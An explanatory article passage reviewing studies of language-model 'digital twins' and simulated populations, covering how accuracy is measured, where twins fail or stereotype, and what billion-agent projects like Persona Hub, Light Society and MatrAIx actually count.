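For the same raw accuracy, a twin's normalised accuracy is also higher if the person it imitates is less consistent. Suppose Ann repeats 90% of her answers when asked again and Bob repeats 60%, and each has a twin that matches 60% of that person's answers. Ann's twin scores 67% (60/90), while Bob's scores 100% (60/60).

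| | Twin matches | Person repeats | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Bob | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

Bob's twin looks perfect even though it is wrong as often as Ann's. The researchers calculate this ratio for each person and then average them, so the least consistent people can raise the average. On the personality questionnaire, the combined twins had a normalised score of 1.00, even though the correlation between twins and people was only 0.86, compared with 0.95 between people's own two attempts.

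A twin can score above 1.00, so even a true score of 1.00 would not mean that it was perfect. Suppose someone has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but ticks the wrong box one time in ten. They will give the same answer twice with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A twin that always gives their settled view will match their answer 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10. Something similar happened when the survey asked whether people's mothers had worked while they were growing up. The GPT-4o twins matched 97% of people's answers, but people repeated only about 92% of their own. The researchers later dropped this question, among others.

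The 2026 version moves normalised accuracy to a supplement and puts the twins' raw accuracy next to people's consistency. This is clearer because readers can see both how often a twin is wrong and how often the person it copies changes their answer.

### Interviews, surveys and simpler methods

The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each person and asked it the same 150 questions. When they built a twin from survey answers, they left out the answer to the question it was predicting.

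| Information about the person | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 35.2% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Interviews and surveys were about equally useful overall, but interviews were better for facts about people's lives and surveys were better for their opinions. Twins given both did better in every part of the survey.

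To find out why the interviews helped, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 search 200 of them for answers to the survey questions. The average interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and good grounds for inferring the answer to another three in ten. For instance, a participant who had "been on disability for about 17 years" was unlikely to have a supervisor at work. For political attitudes and votes, the interview contained or implied the answer only 26% of the time. The twins still led the demographic baseline by five points on questions where the interview neither contained nor implied the answer, and the researchers cannot yet fully explain why.

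The interviews still provided most of their benefit after the researchers randomly removed 80% of each one. The twins' accuracy fell only to 67.1%, which supports Park's hope that a much shorter interview could be enough. A bullet-point summary did nearly as well as the full transcript, so the twins' accuracy depended mainly on what people said rather than how they said it.

Conventional statistics can match the twins if enough people have already answered the question. The researchers trained a standard prediction program on participants' other survey answers, with a separate model for each question. It reached 72.6%, about the same as the combined twins. With only 200 people's answers to the target question, it reached 69.8%, about the same as the interview twins. Anyone who already has survey data on a panel could therefore ask 200 members a new question and predict the other members'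 answers about as well as the interview twins would. Unlike the program, the twins can answer a question nobody has asked before.

Interview twins are also cheaper to question than people. Each answer from a twin costs about 0.3 cents in computing, while participants received about 12 cents per answer in the second round. If the full $60 first payment is counted as the cost of the interview, a twin becomes cheaper overall than the person it copies after about 530 questions.

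The average total variation distance between the twins' shares of answers and the real ones was 0.106 for the combined twins and 0.125 for the interview twins. Both are within the limit of 0.15 that Park recommends. But the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey were closer, at 0.071, so they would have been a better source for someone who wanted only the totals.

The twins' answers to political and social questions also followed their ideology much more closely than real people's answers did. The average correlation was 0.43 for the interview twins and 0.26 for the participants. A pollster using the twins would find too few people whose view on some issue goes against their ideology.

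### Personality and games for real money

The personality questionnaire scores people from 1 to 5 on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each person, the researchers correlated the twin's five scores with the person's own. The average correlation was 0.83 for interview twins, 0.82 for survey twins, 0.86 for combined twins and 0.73 for the demographic baseline.

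These correlations are easy to overrate. The demographic twins reached 0.73 even though their average error was no smaller than if they had given everyone the sample's average scores. A harder test is whether more extraverted participants have more extraverted twins, and likewise for the other traits. On that test, the interview twins' correlation fell to 0.56, while the correlation between people's own answers two weeks apart was 0.86.

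Participants could earn up to $10 through their choices in the games. In one, a player received $5 and decided how much to give to a stranger. Others tested whether players would trust a stranger with money, return money to someone who had trusted them, pay into a common pot, or cooperate when they could gain by betraying their partner.

The interviews did not reduce the average error here. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.28 for interview twins, 0.29 for combined twins and 0.27 for the demographic baseline. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice would have given 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two rounds, so better predictions were possible.

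The interview twins were slightly better at telling generous players from selfish ones. Within each game, their choices correlated on average at 0.11 with those of the people they copied, compared with 0.04 for the demographic baseline and 0.44 for people's own choices two weeks apart. The researchers checked 200 transcripts and found none in which the person said how they would play. The games come closest of all the tests to measuring behaviour with real consequences, and the two-hour interviews helped least with them.

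### Five experiments with exaggerated effects

The researchers also repeated five published experiments with both the people and their twins. In each, they compared answers under two conditions. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between the average answers in the two conditions divided by how much answers vary within a condition.

| Comparison | People | Interview twins | Demographic baseline |
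|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in assigning blame when a nursing home worker switched medicines on purpose or by accident | 0.41 | 0.93 | 2.52 |
| Expected feelings about losing a bonus by a coin flip or by someone's choice | 0.37 | 2.84 | 5.61 |
| Perceived benefit of having stepped into a quarrel between friends or stayed out | 0.90 | 4.70 | 7.38 |
| Willingness to harm a stranger for money after an impersonal or a personal description | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
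| Willingness to trust a client when in a strong or a weak position | 0.33 | 1.73 | 32.37 |

The interview twins correctly showed a clear effect in four experiments and none in the one about harming a stranger. The demographic baseline wrongly showed an effect in that experiment as well. Its implausibly large figure of 32.37 arose because all 513 twins in one group chose the same option and only one of the 539 in the other group did.

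But the interview twins typically overstated effect sizes about fivefold. Researchers who used them to plan the four experiments with clear effects would have recruited 3 to 20 people per group when they needed 21 to 145. The GPT-4o twins were worse at answering the survey but overstated effects less, by a factor of about three, so accuracy on individual answers does not guarantee accuracy on experimental effects.

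The 2024 version reported a correlation of 0.98 between the effect sizes for twins and for people, largely because a programming error inflated the effects in the medicine experiment by a factor of about 23. One experiment that far from the others can produce a high correlation almost by itself. The corrected correlation is 0.68. For the Claude Opus 5.5 interview twins it is 0.91, but with only five experiments the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.99.

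### Differences between political and racial groups

In 2024 Park told Stanford HAI that interviews capture people's idiosyncrasies, so the models "don't resort to making race-based generalizations as often". The researchers measured the gap in accuracy between the group whose answers the twins matched most often and the group they matched least often. The GPT-4o results supported Park's view, but the Claude Opus 5.5 results are less clear.

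| Gap in survey accuracy, in percentage points | Demographic baseline | Interview twins |
|---|---|---|
| Political ideology, GPT-4o | 14.0 | 8.6 |
| Political ideology, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Race, GPT-4o | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Race, Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

GPT-4o matched the answers of extremely liberal participants most often and those of conservatives least often. With Claude Opus 5.5, the political gap was already much smaller at baseline, and the further reduction from interviews could be due to chance. Survey answers reduced the gap more, to 4.5 points on their own and 5.2 points when the twins also had the interview.

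For race, adding the interview to Claude Opus 5.5 doubled the gap. This does not prove that the twins relied on stereotypes, because people's own consistency also differed by 3.7 points between racial groups. Some groups may be harder to match because their answers change more. Normalised accuracy would hide much of this gap because it adjusts for inconsistency. That may be a fair way to judge a model, but it doesn't help someone whose twin gives the wrong answer. The gap between men and women was below one point for every type of twin.

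### The people and questions it covers

The study shows that twins can often predict how Americans will answer questions about their lives and views if they have first talked about these subjects at length. All the interviews were in English, and all the participants had joined an online panel and come back after two weeks. Twins of people who had not come back were about four points less accurate, though the interview and survey data improved their accuracy nearly as much as that of the other twins.

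The researchers warn that an interview has to suit the questions that follow. An interview about fashion, for example, would help little in predicting exercise habits. Twins that other researchers built from survey answers did considerably worse on new questions.

The study did not test whether the twins could predict purchases or future votes. The survey asked participants whom they had voted for in 2016, but a twin that correctly reports a past vote may still fail to predict the next one. The twins also did not interact with each other. Even in the games, the researchers paired the human players only afterwards, to work out their bonuses. The results therefore cannot show whether 1,052 twins would start a rumour or a bank run in the same circumstances as the people they imitate.

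Simile cannot sell these twins, because the participants agreed only to academic use of their data. Its commercial twins come from other interviews and need their own tests. Simile's three founders co-wrote the study, as did Robb Willer, who owns shares in the company. The researchers have published their code and overall results, and other academics can apply for the survey answers. The interviews remain private because two hours of someone's life story is hard to anonymize.

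## An independent test of digital twins on 164 new questions

Digital twins did much worse when researchers at Columbia University tested them on a wider range of questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of 1,784 Americans from their answers to about 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins. The twins were hardly more accurate than a baseline that used only 14 demographic facts, and only slightly better than it at predicting who would give higher answers than other people. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, and the researchers declare no competing interests.

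### Five hundred answers from each person

The twins come from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released in *Database Report* so that anyone could build and test twins. More than 2,000 Americans answered its questions in four sessions totalling almost two and a half hours. Over half of the questions, 279, came from personality tests. Another 85 measured cognitive abilities, 48 came from experiments on common errors of judgement, 40 from a pricing study and 34 from tests of economic preferences. The remaining 14 covered demographics such as age, religion, income and political party.

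To make a twin, the researchers put all of a person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt of GPT-4.1, a model released in April 2025. They told it to answer new questions as that person would and to allow for human "cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

Between April and June 2025, the researchers invited the same people back for the new studies, which social scientists had designed on subjects they wanted to investigate. Participants said whether they would share odd news headlines, for example, or apply for a job at a company that uses hiring algorithms. They judged targeted adverts, hidden fees and people who donate to both political parties. The researchers fixed the studies' 164 outcomes in advance so that they could not later pick the ones that suited them. If a study randomly assigned people to different versions of a question, each twin received the same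 version as its person.

### Little gain in accuracy

The researchers measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer came to its person's:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the answers differ by 1 and the scale has a range of 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The next table also gives the average error on a 1-to-7 scale that corresponds to each accuracy.

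| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average error on a 1–7 scale | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 1.51 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.52 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 1.60 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 2.23 | 0.001 |

The difference of 0.002 between the twins and the demographic baseline could easily be due to chance. The twins beat GPT-4.1 when it was given no personal information, but only by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

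Even random answers score 0.629, because this measure gives partial credit for near misses. If people's answers were spread evenly along a slider from 0 to 100, a program that always answered 50 would be off by 25 on average and score 0.75, about the same as the twins.

The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others have twins that also gave higher answers. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means that when two people give different answers, their twins' answers fall in the same order about 56 times in 100. The rate would be about 55 for the demographic baseline and 50 for random guessing. Peng and colleagues compare the twins' correlation to the one between height and intelligence. Even the model without personal information reaches 0.080, because participants saw different versions of some questions and the version affected their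 answers.

The twins' averages were not very accurate either. They typically missed the real average by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. The researchers calculated that asking ten randomly chosen people would give about as good an estimate. Some averages were much better. The twins' average ratings put advertising practices in nearly the same order as people's did for how much they invade privacy, although individual people's ratings barely correlated with their twins'.

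### How accuracy can be high when correlation is low

In this invented example, five people rate how likely they are to buy an electric bicycle, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). Each person has two digital twins, built in different ways.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Twins that stay near the average | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
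| Twins that are two points too high | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The twins in the middle row are more accurate, but they wouldn't help a shop that wants to offer test rides to the two most likely buyers, because Chloe's twin gives the highest rating and the other four are tied. The twins in the bottom row correctly identify Dev and Eva as the two most likely buyers, but a shop that ordered stock based on their ratings would be left with many unsold bicycles.

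Something similar happened when participants rated how little control they felt they had. Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at distinguishing people who felt less control from those who felt more, even though the twins' individual predictions were only slightly closer to the participants' real answers. Correlations were also relatively high for questions about cognition and technology, but lower for political questions and those where one answer makes a better impression than the others.

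### Twins too much like the model and their group

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distort people. One is that the twins are not individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In an extreme case, almost every twin answered that its person's father had finished high school and gone no further. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the one GPT-4.1 gave without any personal information (0.175 of the scale away) than to its own person's answer (0.252 away).

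A simulated world population with this fault would have too few people at the extremes. In the riot example, the riot wouldn't start if the twin of the one person willing to riot alone were a little more like everyone else. A simulation of a bank run could get the average depositor's nervousness right but leave out the few who withdraw their money first.

The twins' answers were also stereotyped. They were closest to those of the demographic baseline, at a distance of only 0.132, so most of the other information about a person made little difference. Among both people and twins, conservatives were less keen than liberals on government regulation of fees, but the twins of liberals supported it more strongly than real liberals did. The opinions of the twins built from interviews also followed their ideology too closely.

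These two distortions can occur together. The twins differ too little from one another overall, but too many of their differences follow group lines. In a simulated world, people of the same age, religion and party would agree too often, and opposing groups would seem further apart than they are. A simulated peace agreement might then collapse over a division the model had exaggerated.

### Less accurate for poorer and less educated people

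Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The political pattern may depend on the model and the questions, because the GPT-4o twins in the interview study matched extremely liberal people most often.

All the participants were American, so the study cannot show how accurate twins would be elsewhere. Within the United States, twins are less accurate for people with less income and education. If the same is true worldwide, a simulation of everyone would be least accurate for most of the world's people, who are poorer and have had less schooling than most Americans. The errors would also be hard to find, because researchers have less survey data from poor countries to check the twins against.

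### A favourable view of people and technology

The twins were more likely than the people they simulated to answer that others are fair and can be trusted. Their answers showed more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, but they were also more likely to answer that people should take care of themselves, so their bias was not consistently left-wing or right-wing. Their answers were less opposed to hiring algorithms, rated targeted advertising as less intrusive, and reported less time on Netflix and TikTok.

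More information about a person may not correct such a slant. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), a Columbia project page about this research, reports that richer descriptions of people can make simulated answers more progressive.

A government that used these twins to gauge opposition to facial recognition or automated benefit decisions would probably underestimate it. Excess trust could also affect how simulated people behave towards one another. They might cooperate on climate policy more readily than real people would, or leave their money in a failing bank for longer.

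The researchers also found that twins undervalue human work if they know a human did it. Participants and twins rated the creativity of ideas, some from people and some from twins. Without labels, people preferred the twins' ideas and the twins preferred the people's. When labels showed the source, people lowered their ratings of the AI's ideas, whereas the twins lowered their ratings of the humans'. A publisher who asked such twins whether readers mind books written by AI could get the answer backwards. A simulation might show no demand for human artists and advisers even if real customers still wanted them.

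### Twins that know too much

The twins knew the fees that companies charge almost perfectly, while the people they were modeled on often got them wrong. The twins were also more likely than those people to choose what they watched online strategically, to influence later recommendations. They failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which people like a product more when a clearly worse version of it appears beside it.

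But the twins could behave irrationally when a famous experiment had found that people do. In one study, people tended to stay with a green electricity plan if they were already enrolled in it. The same people showed no such default effect when the choice was about organ donation, the subject of a classic paper on default options. The twins showed a strong default effect for organ donation and none for electricity, probably because they were reproducing the published finding rather than predicting what these people would do.

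A government that tested a campaign against misinformation on digital twins could make a similar mistake and pay for one that doesn't work on people. Earlier research had found that people share fewer false political headlines if someone first prompts them to think about accuracy. When 1,003 participants considered entertainment headlines instead, the prompt had no clear effect on them, but it worked on their twins, as the earlier research would suggest.

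Many of the events Simile wants to study depend on ignorance and mistakes. If every simulated depositor knows exactly how deposit insurance works, a rumour is less likely to cause a bank run.

Experience with people does not seem enough to correct for these distortions. The researchers described five of the experiments to 68 people, mostly academics, managers and students, and asked them to predict the results. The effect on people was within the margin of error of the group's predictions in all five experiments, but the effect on twins was in only two.

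### Why this result and the 85% figure can both be right

The interview study and the Columbia study differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Interview twins (85%) | Columbia twins |
|---|---|---|
| Data about each person | Two-hour interview about their life | About 500 answers, mostly to psychological tests |
| Main test | A long-running survey about people's lives and opinions | 19 new studies, many about unfamiliar material |
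| Demographic baseline | 5 facts | 14 facts |
| Score | Exact matches, divided by how often people repeat their own answers | Closeness on the scale |
| Correlation | Mainly across questions, for one person at a time | Across people, for one question at a time |

Much of the contrast comes from the choice of score alone. The Twin-2K-500 twins, which looked weak in the new studies, were about 72% accurate when Toubia and colleagues first tested them on answers held back from the original surveys. Dividing that by people's own consistency gave 88%, slightly more than the interview twins' 85%. That test had no demographic baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 88% came from personal data.

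High correlations are also easier to get across questions than across people, as the interview study's personality results showed. Nearly everyone rates themselves higher on "I am a reliable worker" than on "I start quarrels", so a twin can reproduce that pattern without any information about the person it simulates.

The results also depend on which questions are asked. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* that the two-hour interviews covered many of the same areas of life, including family and politics, as the survey that followed. This overlap cannot be the whole explanation for the interview twins' results, since they beat their baseline even on questions that the interview did not help to answer. But in the games for real money, which the interviews had not touched on, the twins' correlation with people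 was only 0.11, lower than the Columbia average.

The studies also produced similar estimates of how many people's answers a conventional statistical program needs to match the twins. Peng and colleagues trained such a program on some participants' answers to each new question and used it to predict the other participants' answers. It needed answers from about 180 people to equal the twins' correlation, while a similar program needed about 200 to equal the interview twins' accuracy.

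### Interviews, newer models and fine-tuning

Simile could reply that people reveal more in an interview than in a questionnaire. Deng and colleagues, including Toubia, tested this on American homeowners, who spent about half an hour answering questions about windows, doors and one manufacturer. Some spoke to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions, and others recorded answers to a fixed list. The researchers then built twins and had them predict each person's ratings of the manufacturer's mailers and commercials.

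| Ratings accuracy | Demographic baseline | With interview |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | 0.726 | 0.742 |
| AI interviewer | 0.731 | 0.743 |

The interviews improved accuracy by less than two percentage points, though this was more than the 500 answers had in the earlier study. The gain from the AI interviews could have been due to chance. People spoke for almost twice as long to the AI interviewer, but this did not make their twins more accurate. These interviews were shorter and narrower than Simile's, so they do not rule out a larger benefit from a two-hour life story.

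The relevance of the data probably matters more than whether it comes from an interview. In the study behind the 85% figure, answers to other questions in the same survey were just as useful as the interview. Deng and colleagues found that predictions were better when people had already mentioned the reasons for their ratings in their interviews, and when the twin had been given its person's reaction to another advert of the same type. Personality tests reveal little about how someone will react to a particular headline or hidden fee, which may be why 500 answers helped so little.

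Another possible reply is that GPT-4.1 is now an old model. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but none did significantly better. Their highest correlation was 0.232, with GPT-4.1 set to choose the most probable words instead of drawing them partly at random. Much stronger models have come out since.

Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models help modestly. Wang and colleagues had six models imitate Democrats and Republicans who had estimated how the other party saw them. After removing differences between the groups, the average correlation between real and simulated people was 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.222 for GPT-5.4. It rose from 0.017 to 0.111 between an older and a newer Llama model but fell slightly between two versions of Qwen. In the interview study, Claude Opus 5.5 matched more survey answers than GPT-4o had, but its twins were still little help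 in predicting how people would play the money games.

The 12 studies that Wang and colleagues reconstructed came from the original Twin-2K-500 surveys, and the twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini. The median correlation within each experimental group was only 0.028. If any of the 12 studies had fallen 10% short of its original number of participants, the twins could not have made up the difference.

The Columbia researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers, but its predictions in the new studies were no better. They also tried Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It was more accurate than the original Llama but less accurate than GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on Upworthy's headline tests did greatly improve predictions of other Upworthy tests, but there the training data closely resembled what the model had to predict.

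Some answers may be hard to predict from this kind of data. Even after the statistical program was trained on 650 people's answers to the same question, the correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. A better language model could find patterns that the program missed. But if the 500 answers contain little information about how someone will react to a new situation, Simile will need different data about people as well as better models.

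## A billion agents and 8.3 billion profiles: what the large numbers count

Three research projects have assembled a billion or more simulated people. The Chinese technology company Tencent generated a billion short descriptions of people in 2024. In 2025, Chinese researchers used a system they call Light Society to spread opinions through a network of a billion agents. In August 2026, a project led from Harvard and MIT announced MatrAIx, with 8.3 billion profiles, about one for every person alive. Together, the three projects questioned only 355 people about themselves and took everything else from existing data or language models.

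| Project | Number | What the number counts | Where the information about people comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's Persona Hub | 1,015,863,523 | Descriptions of one or two sentences | Web pages, interpreted by a language model |
| Light Society | 1 billion | Positions in a simulated network | 10,000 profiles from an international survey |
| MatrAIx | 8.3 billion | Lists of traits | Published statistics and existing records of real people, plus 355 volunteers |

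### Tencent's billion descriptions

*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate varied training material for language models. A model asked repeatedly for a maths problem produces similar problems, but they differ if each request also mentions a different character, such as a removals driver or a chemist. To find enough characters, the researchers showed a model web pages and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. For example, the model inferred a paediatric nurse from a guideline on giving injections to children.

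This method misses people who leave few traces on the web, and the researchers give children and beggars as examples. So they also asked the model who might be close to each character, then asked the same about each new character, up to six steps from the original. From the nurse, the model produced a child with a chronic illness. The researchers then deleted near-duplicate descriptions.

The descriptions served their purpose, as a small model trained on the resulting maths problems scored 65% on a standard test, matching a much larger OpenAI model of the time. But the descriptions do not form a synthetic population, because nothing makes the share of nurses or farmers match the real one. Hundreds of millions of people grow food on small plots of land, and a one-sentence description of one would fit many of the others, so deleting near-duplicates tends to leave them underrepresented.

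Other projects start from official statistics. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes Nemotron-Personas, a collection of personas from the chip company Nvidia that takes the mix of people in each region from census and administrative data. Like silicon sampling, this method corrects the proportions but not the model's mistakes about each kind of person.

Swyx of Latent Space asked Park why Simile interviews people when it could combine every profession with every background, which is how Swyx remembered Tencent's method. Park admired the scale of Tencent's project but replied that anyone who simulates people this way is "merely retrieving the knowledge that is already embedded in the model". If that knowledge were good enough, he said, simulation would be a solved problem.

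His objection also applies to the method Tencent actually used. Language models infer the nurse from a web page and then generate the nurse's answers, so no real nurse can correct them. Still, collecting data about real people does not guarantee better predictions. In the Columbia study, twins given 500 of a person's answers were hardly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts.

### How Light Society reached a billion agents

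The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that simulating a large society means trading off computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each one, and that even three agents like those in Smallville are demanding to run. Some earlier platforms handled up to a million agents, and the largest reached about ten million.

Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, got to a billion by doing almost all of the language model's work in advance:

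1. They took 10,000 profiles from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their lives and beliefs. A profile lists facts such as age, country, religion, education, job and income. Each one serves for about 100,000 agents.
2. They described some 400,000 encounters per topic to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. In each encounter, one person tries to influence another, and both agree with a statement, disagree with it or are neutral. Gemini decided what the second person thought afterwards.
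3. They trained a much smaller model to imitate Gemini's decisions.
4. They had the small model decide every possible encounter and stored the results in a table. With 10,000 profiles and three opinions on each side, the table has 10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3 = 900 million entries.
5. During the simulation, the program looks up each encounter in the table.

No language model runs while the billion agents influence one another. Two agents with the same profile and the same opinion react identically to the same encounter, so there are only 30,000 kinds of agent (10,000 profiles × 3 opinions). Within each kind, agents differ only in their connections. A computer generated these connections so that a few agents have very many and most have few.

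The best-connected 200 million agents acted as influencers. In each of 100 rounds, two million of them tried to influence all the less-connected agents they were linked to. When half the influencers agreed that automation by AI would cause mass unemployment and the other half were neutral, the population moved towards agreement. When half disagreed and half were neutral, the population moved only to neutral. Better-educated agents were more persuasive and harder to persuade.

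The population moved towards disagreeing that the Earth is flat, even though half the influencers agreed and none disagreed. The result is sensible, but it comes from Gemini's prediction of how people react to such a claim, which is the kind of retrieval Park describes.

### Precise results from an untested model

Guan and colleagues ran the billion-agent simulation of the flat-Earth debate five times with different random choices of influencers. The share of agents holding each opinion varied by less than a hundredth of one percent. Chance therefore has little effect on the simulation's results, but agreement between runs does not measure how closely the simulation matches a real public.

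Other choices affected the results far more than chance did. In encounters about whether short videos shorten attention spans, 30.1% of agents changed their opinion when the conversation was in Chinese, compared with 25.3% in French. The researchers also tried five types of small model on the unemployment question. Depending on the type, the share of encounters that changed someone's mind differed from Gemini's by between 8.6 and 19.4 percentage points, and the researchers chose a type with a small gap. All of these comparisons were with Gemini, so even a perfect imitation would have reproduced Gemini's mistakes about people.

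The researchers also had agents play a trust game, as the participants in the Stanford study did. One player decides how much of $10 to send to a stranger, who receives three times that amount and can return some of it. Agents with more education or a higher social class sent more, and agents under 35 sent more than those over 54. The average amount depended on which language model ran the agents.

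As the number of players grew, the difference between age groups became clearer. Guan and colleagues see this as a way to discover social patterns that small simulations miss. But adding players only gives a more precise estimate of how the model plays when prompted as a young or old person. It can't show whether real young people are less trusting than real older people. The survey supplied 96,125 usable profiles, so any game with more players than that has to reuse some.

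One result did come close to human behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. The agents offered 41% on average, and people in experiments typically offer 40–50%. But the game is one of the most famous experiments in economics, so Gemini may have learned the usual result from its training text. The researchers recommend treating Light Society's results as hypotheses to test on people.

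### How MatrAIx made 8.3 billion profiles

Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, describe each person by up to 1,290 traits, including age, income, risk tolerance, hobbies and use of emoji. For most profiles, a program draws one trait after another, and the traits it has already drawn affect the next. The probability of each value v is proportional to three numbers multiplied together:

P(v) ∝ π(v) × r(v) × m(v)

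Here π is how common the value is in the whole population, r raises or lowers it for people with the traits drawn so far, and m is 0 for impossible combinations and 1 for all others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of people speak English natively, 20% speak some and 75% speak none. The program has drawn a North American whose main language is English. It might multiply the first share by 18 and the second by 0.5, and it rules out the third. The shares are now 90% for native English and 10% for some English, so the profile gets native English nine times out of ten.

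The program links two traits only if a source reports how they are related. Often no source does, because one survey covers income and another covers personality. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that existing datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct realistic whole people. A profile can therefore be free of contradictions and still combine hobbies, values and habits that rarely occur together.

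The total of 8.3 billion is also a choice. If the program ran ten times as long, it would produce 83 billion profiles without any new information about anyone.

Li and colleagues have released about a million of the profiles, of which 599,847 come from records of real people. More than half of those records are Wikipedia biographies, and most of the rest come from a survey of programmers, Amazon reviews and the American General Social Survey. The volunteers account for 355. The researchers added 400,000 generated profiles, chosen so that the whole set roughly matches the world's population by age, region, gender, and urban or rural residence. They do not claim that it matches on the other traits.

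More detail can make profiles more useful. *DeepPersona* (2025) criticises existing profiles as shallow and reports that richer ones narrowed the gap between simulated citizens' personality scores and real national results by 17%, though most of the gap remained.

### What 366 out of 400 measures

Li and colleagues had language models play some of the profiles in 18,189 trials on eight main tasks, or about one trial for every 456,000 profiles. The project is meant for testing products, and its agents did not interact with each other. Each one answered a survey, talked to a chatbot, or used a website or app.

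A separate test produced the project's headline figure of 91.5%. The researchers chose ten traits, mostly matters of style such as politeness, humour, jargon and how many comments someone writes in computer code. For each trait, in each of the four settings, five agents had a profile with the trait and five had a profile with its opposite, which gives 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 trials. A trial succeeded if the agent behaved as its profile required. An agent whose profile called for many comments, for instance, had to put one on nearly every line. Claude Opus 4.8 played all the agents and judged them, and it counted 366 successes.

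An agent that ignored its profile would succeed at most half the time on average, because its usual style could not fit both a trait and its opposite. The result is therefore clear evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 followed the profiles, but not that a real person with the same profile would behave that way. Li and colleagues call every result "a persona-agent result, not a direct claim about how a person would behave".

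A perfect score could even be a bad sign. Polite people are sometimes curt, and frugal people sometimes buy an expensive coffee. An agent that acts out its trait every time would pass this test but be unrealistically consistent.

The failures came partly from how AI companies train their models. None of the five agents that were supposed to be impolite in an app were. When GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, played the same profiles, the score fell to 317 out of 400, or 79%. The model failed all 20 trials that called for a long-winded person.

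In the main trials, the choice of model could matter more than the profiles. On one product page, the share of agents choosing a paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9%, depending on which of three models played the same profiles. That is a total variation distance of at least 0.71, almost five times the limit that Park considers good enough for decisions. Across 88 outcomes, two models typically agreed about a given profile no more often than they would by chance. The models were more consistent when a trait was directly relevant, as in a task with the financial software OpenBB, where all three put the agents' four assigned levels of trust in the same order.

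Li and colleagues propose a better test, which they have not yet run. They would build a profile from the first half of a real conversation, have a model continue the conversation, and compare the model's version with what the person actually wrote. They would then repeat the test with profiles swapped between people. If the swapped profiles did just as well, the profiles would be adding nothing specific to the individual.

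### Interviewing eight billion people

Simile's twins start from real people, so adding more of them is much harder. Interviewing eight billion people for two hours each would take 16 billion hours. AI interviewers can talk to any number of people at once, so the main obstacle is finding everyone and persuading them to take part.

Park told Latent Space that Simile collects data from tens of thousands of people a week. If that means 50,000, reaching eight billion people would take 160,000 weeks, or about 3,000 years. Simile would never finish at that rate, because it would reach 2.6 million people a year while roughly 130 million are born. To finish in ten years, it would need to reach about 15 million people a week, 300 times as many.

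Participants in the Stanford study received $60 for their interview and first tests. Paying everyone that much would cost $480 billion. Many people would accept less, especially in poorer countries, and the 15-minute session that Park described to Sequoia Capital would reduce the total time to two billion hours. But a shorter interview would not help the company reach people who live far from any recruiter or do not want to talk. Answers also go out of date, so the company would have to interview many people again.

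### Running eight billion twins

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose each twin makes 100 decisions a day and each decision uses 1,000 tokens. The total is

8 billion × 100 × 1,000 = 800 trillion tokens per simulated day.

At $0.10 per million tokens, that costs $80 million a day. This is a low estimate for twins based on long interviews, because the average participant's side of a Stanford interview is nearly 9,000 tokens long. A thousand tokens can hold only a summary, although summaries did nearly as well as full transcripts in the Stanford study.

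The 0.3 cents that an interview twin's answer cost in the study's November 2026 version is 30 times the 0.01 cents assumed here.
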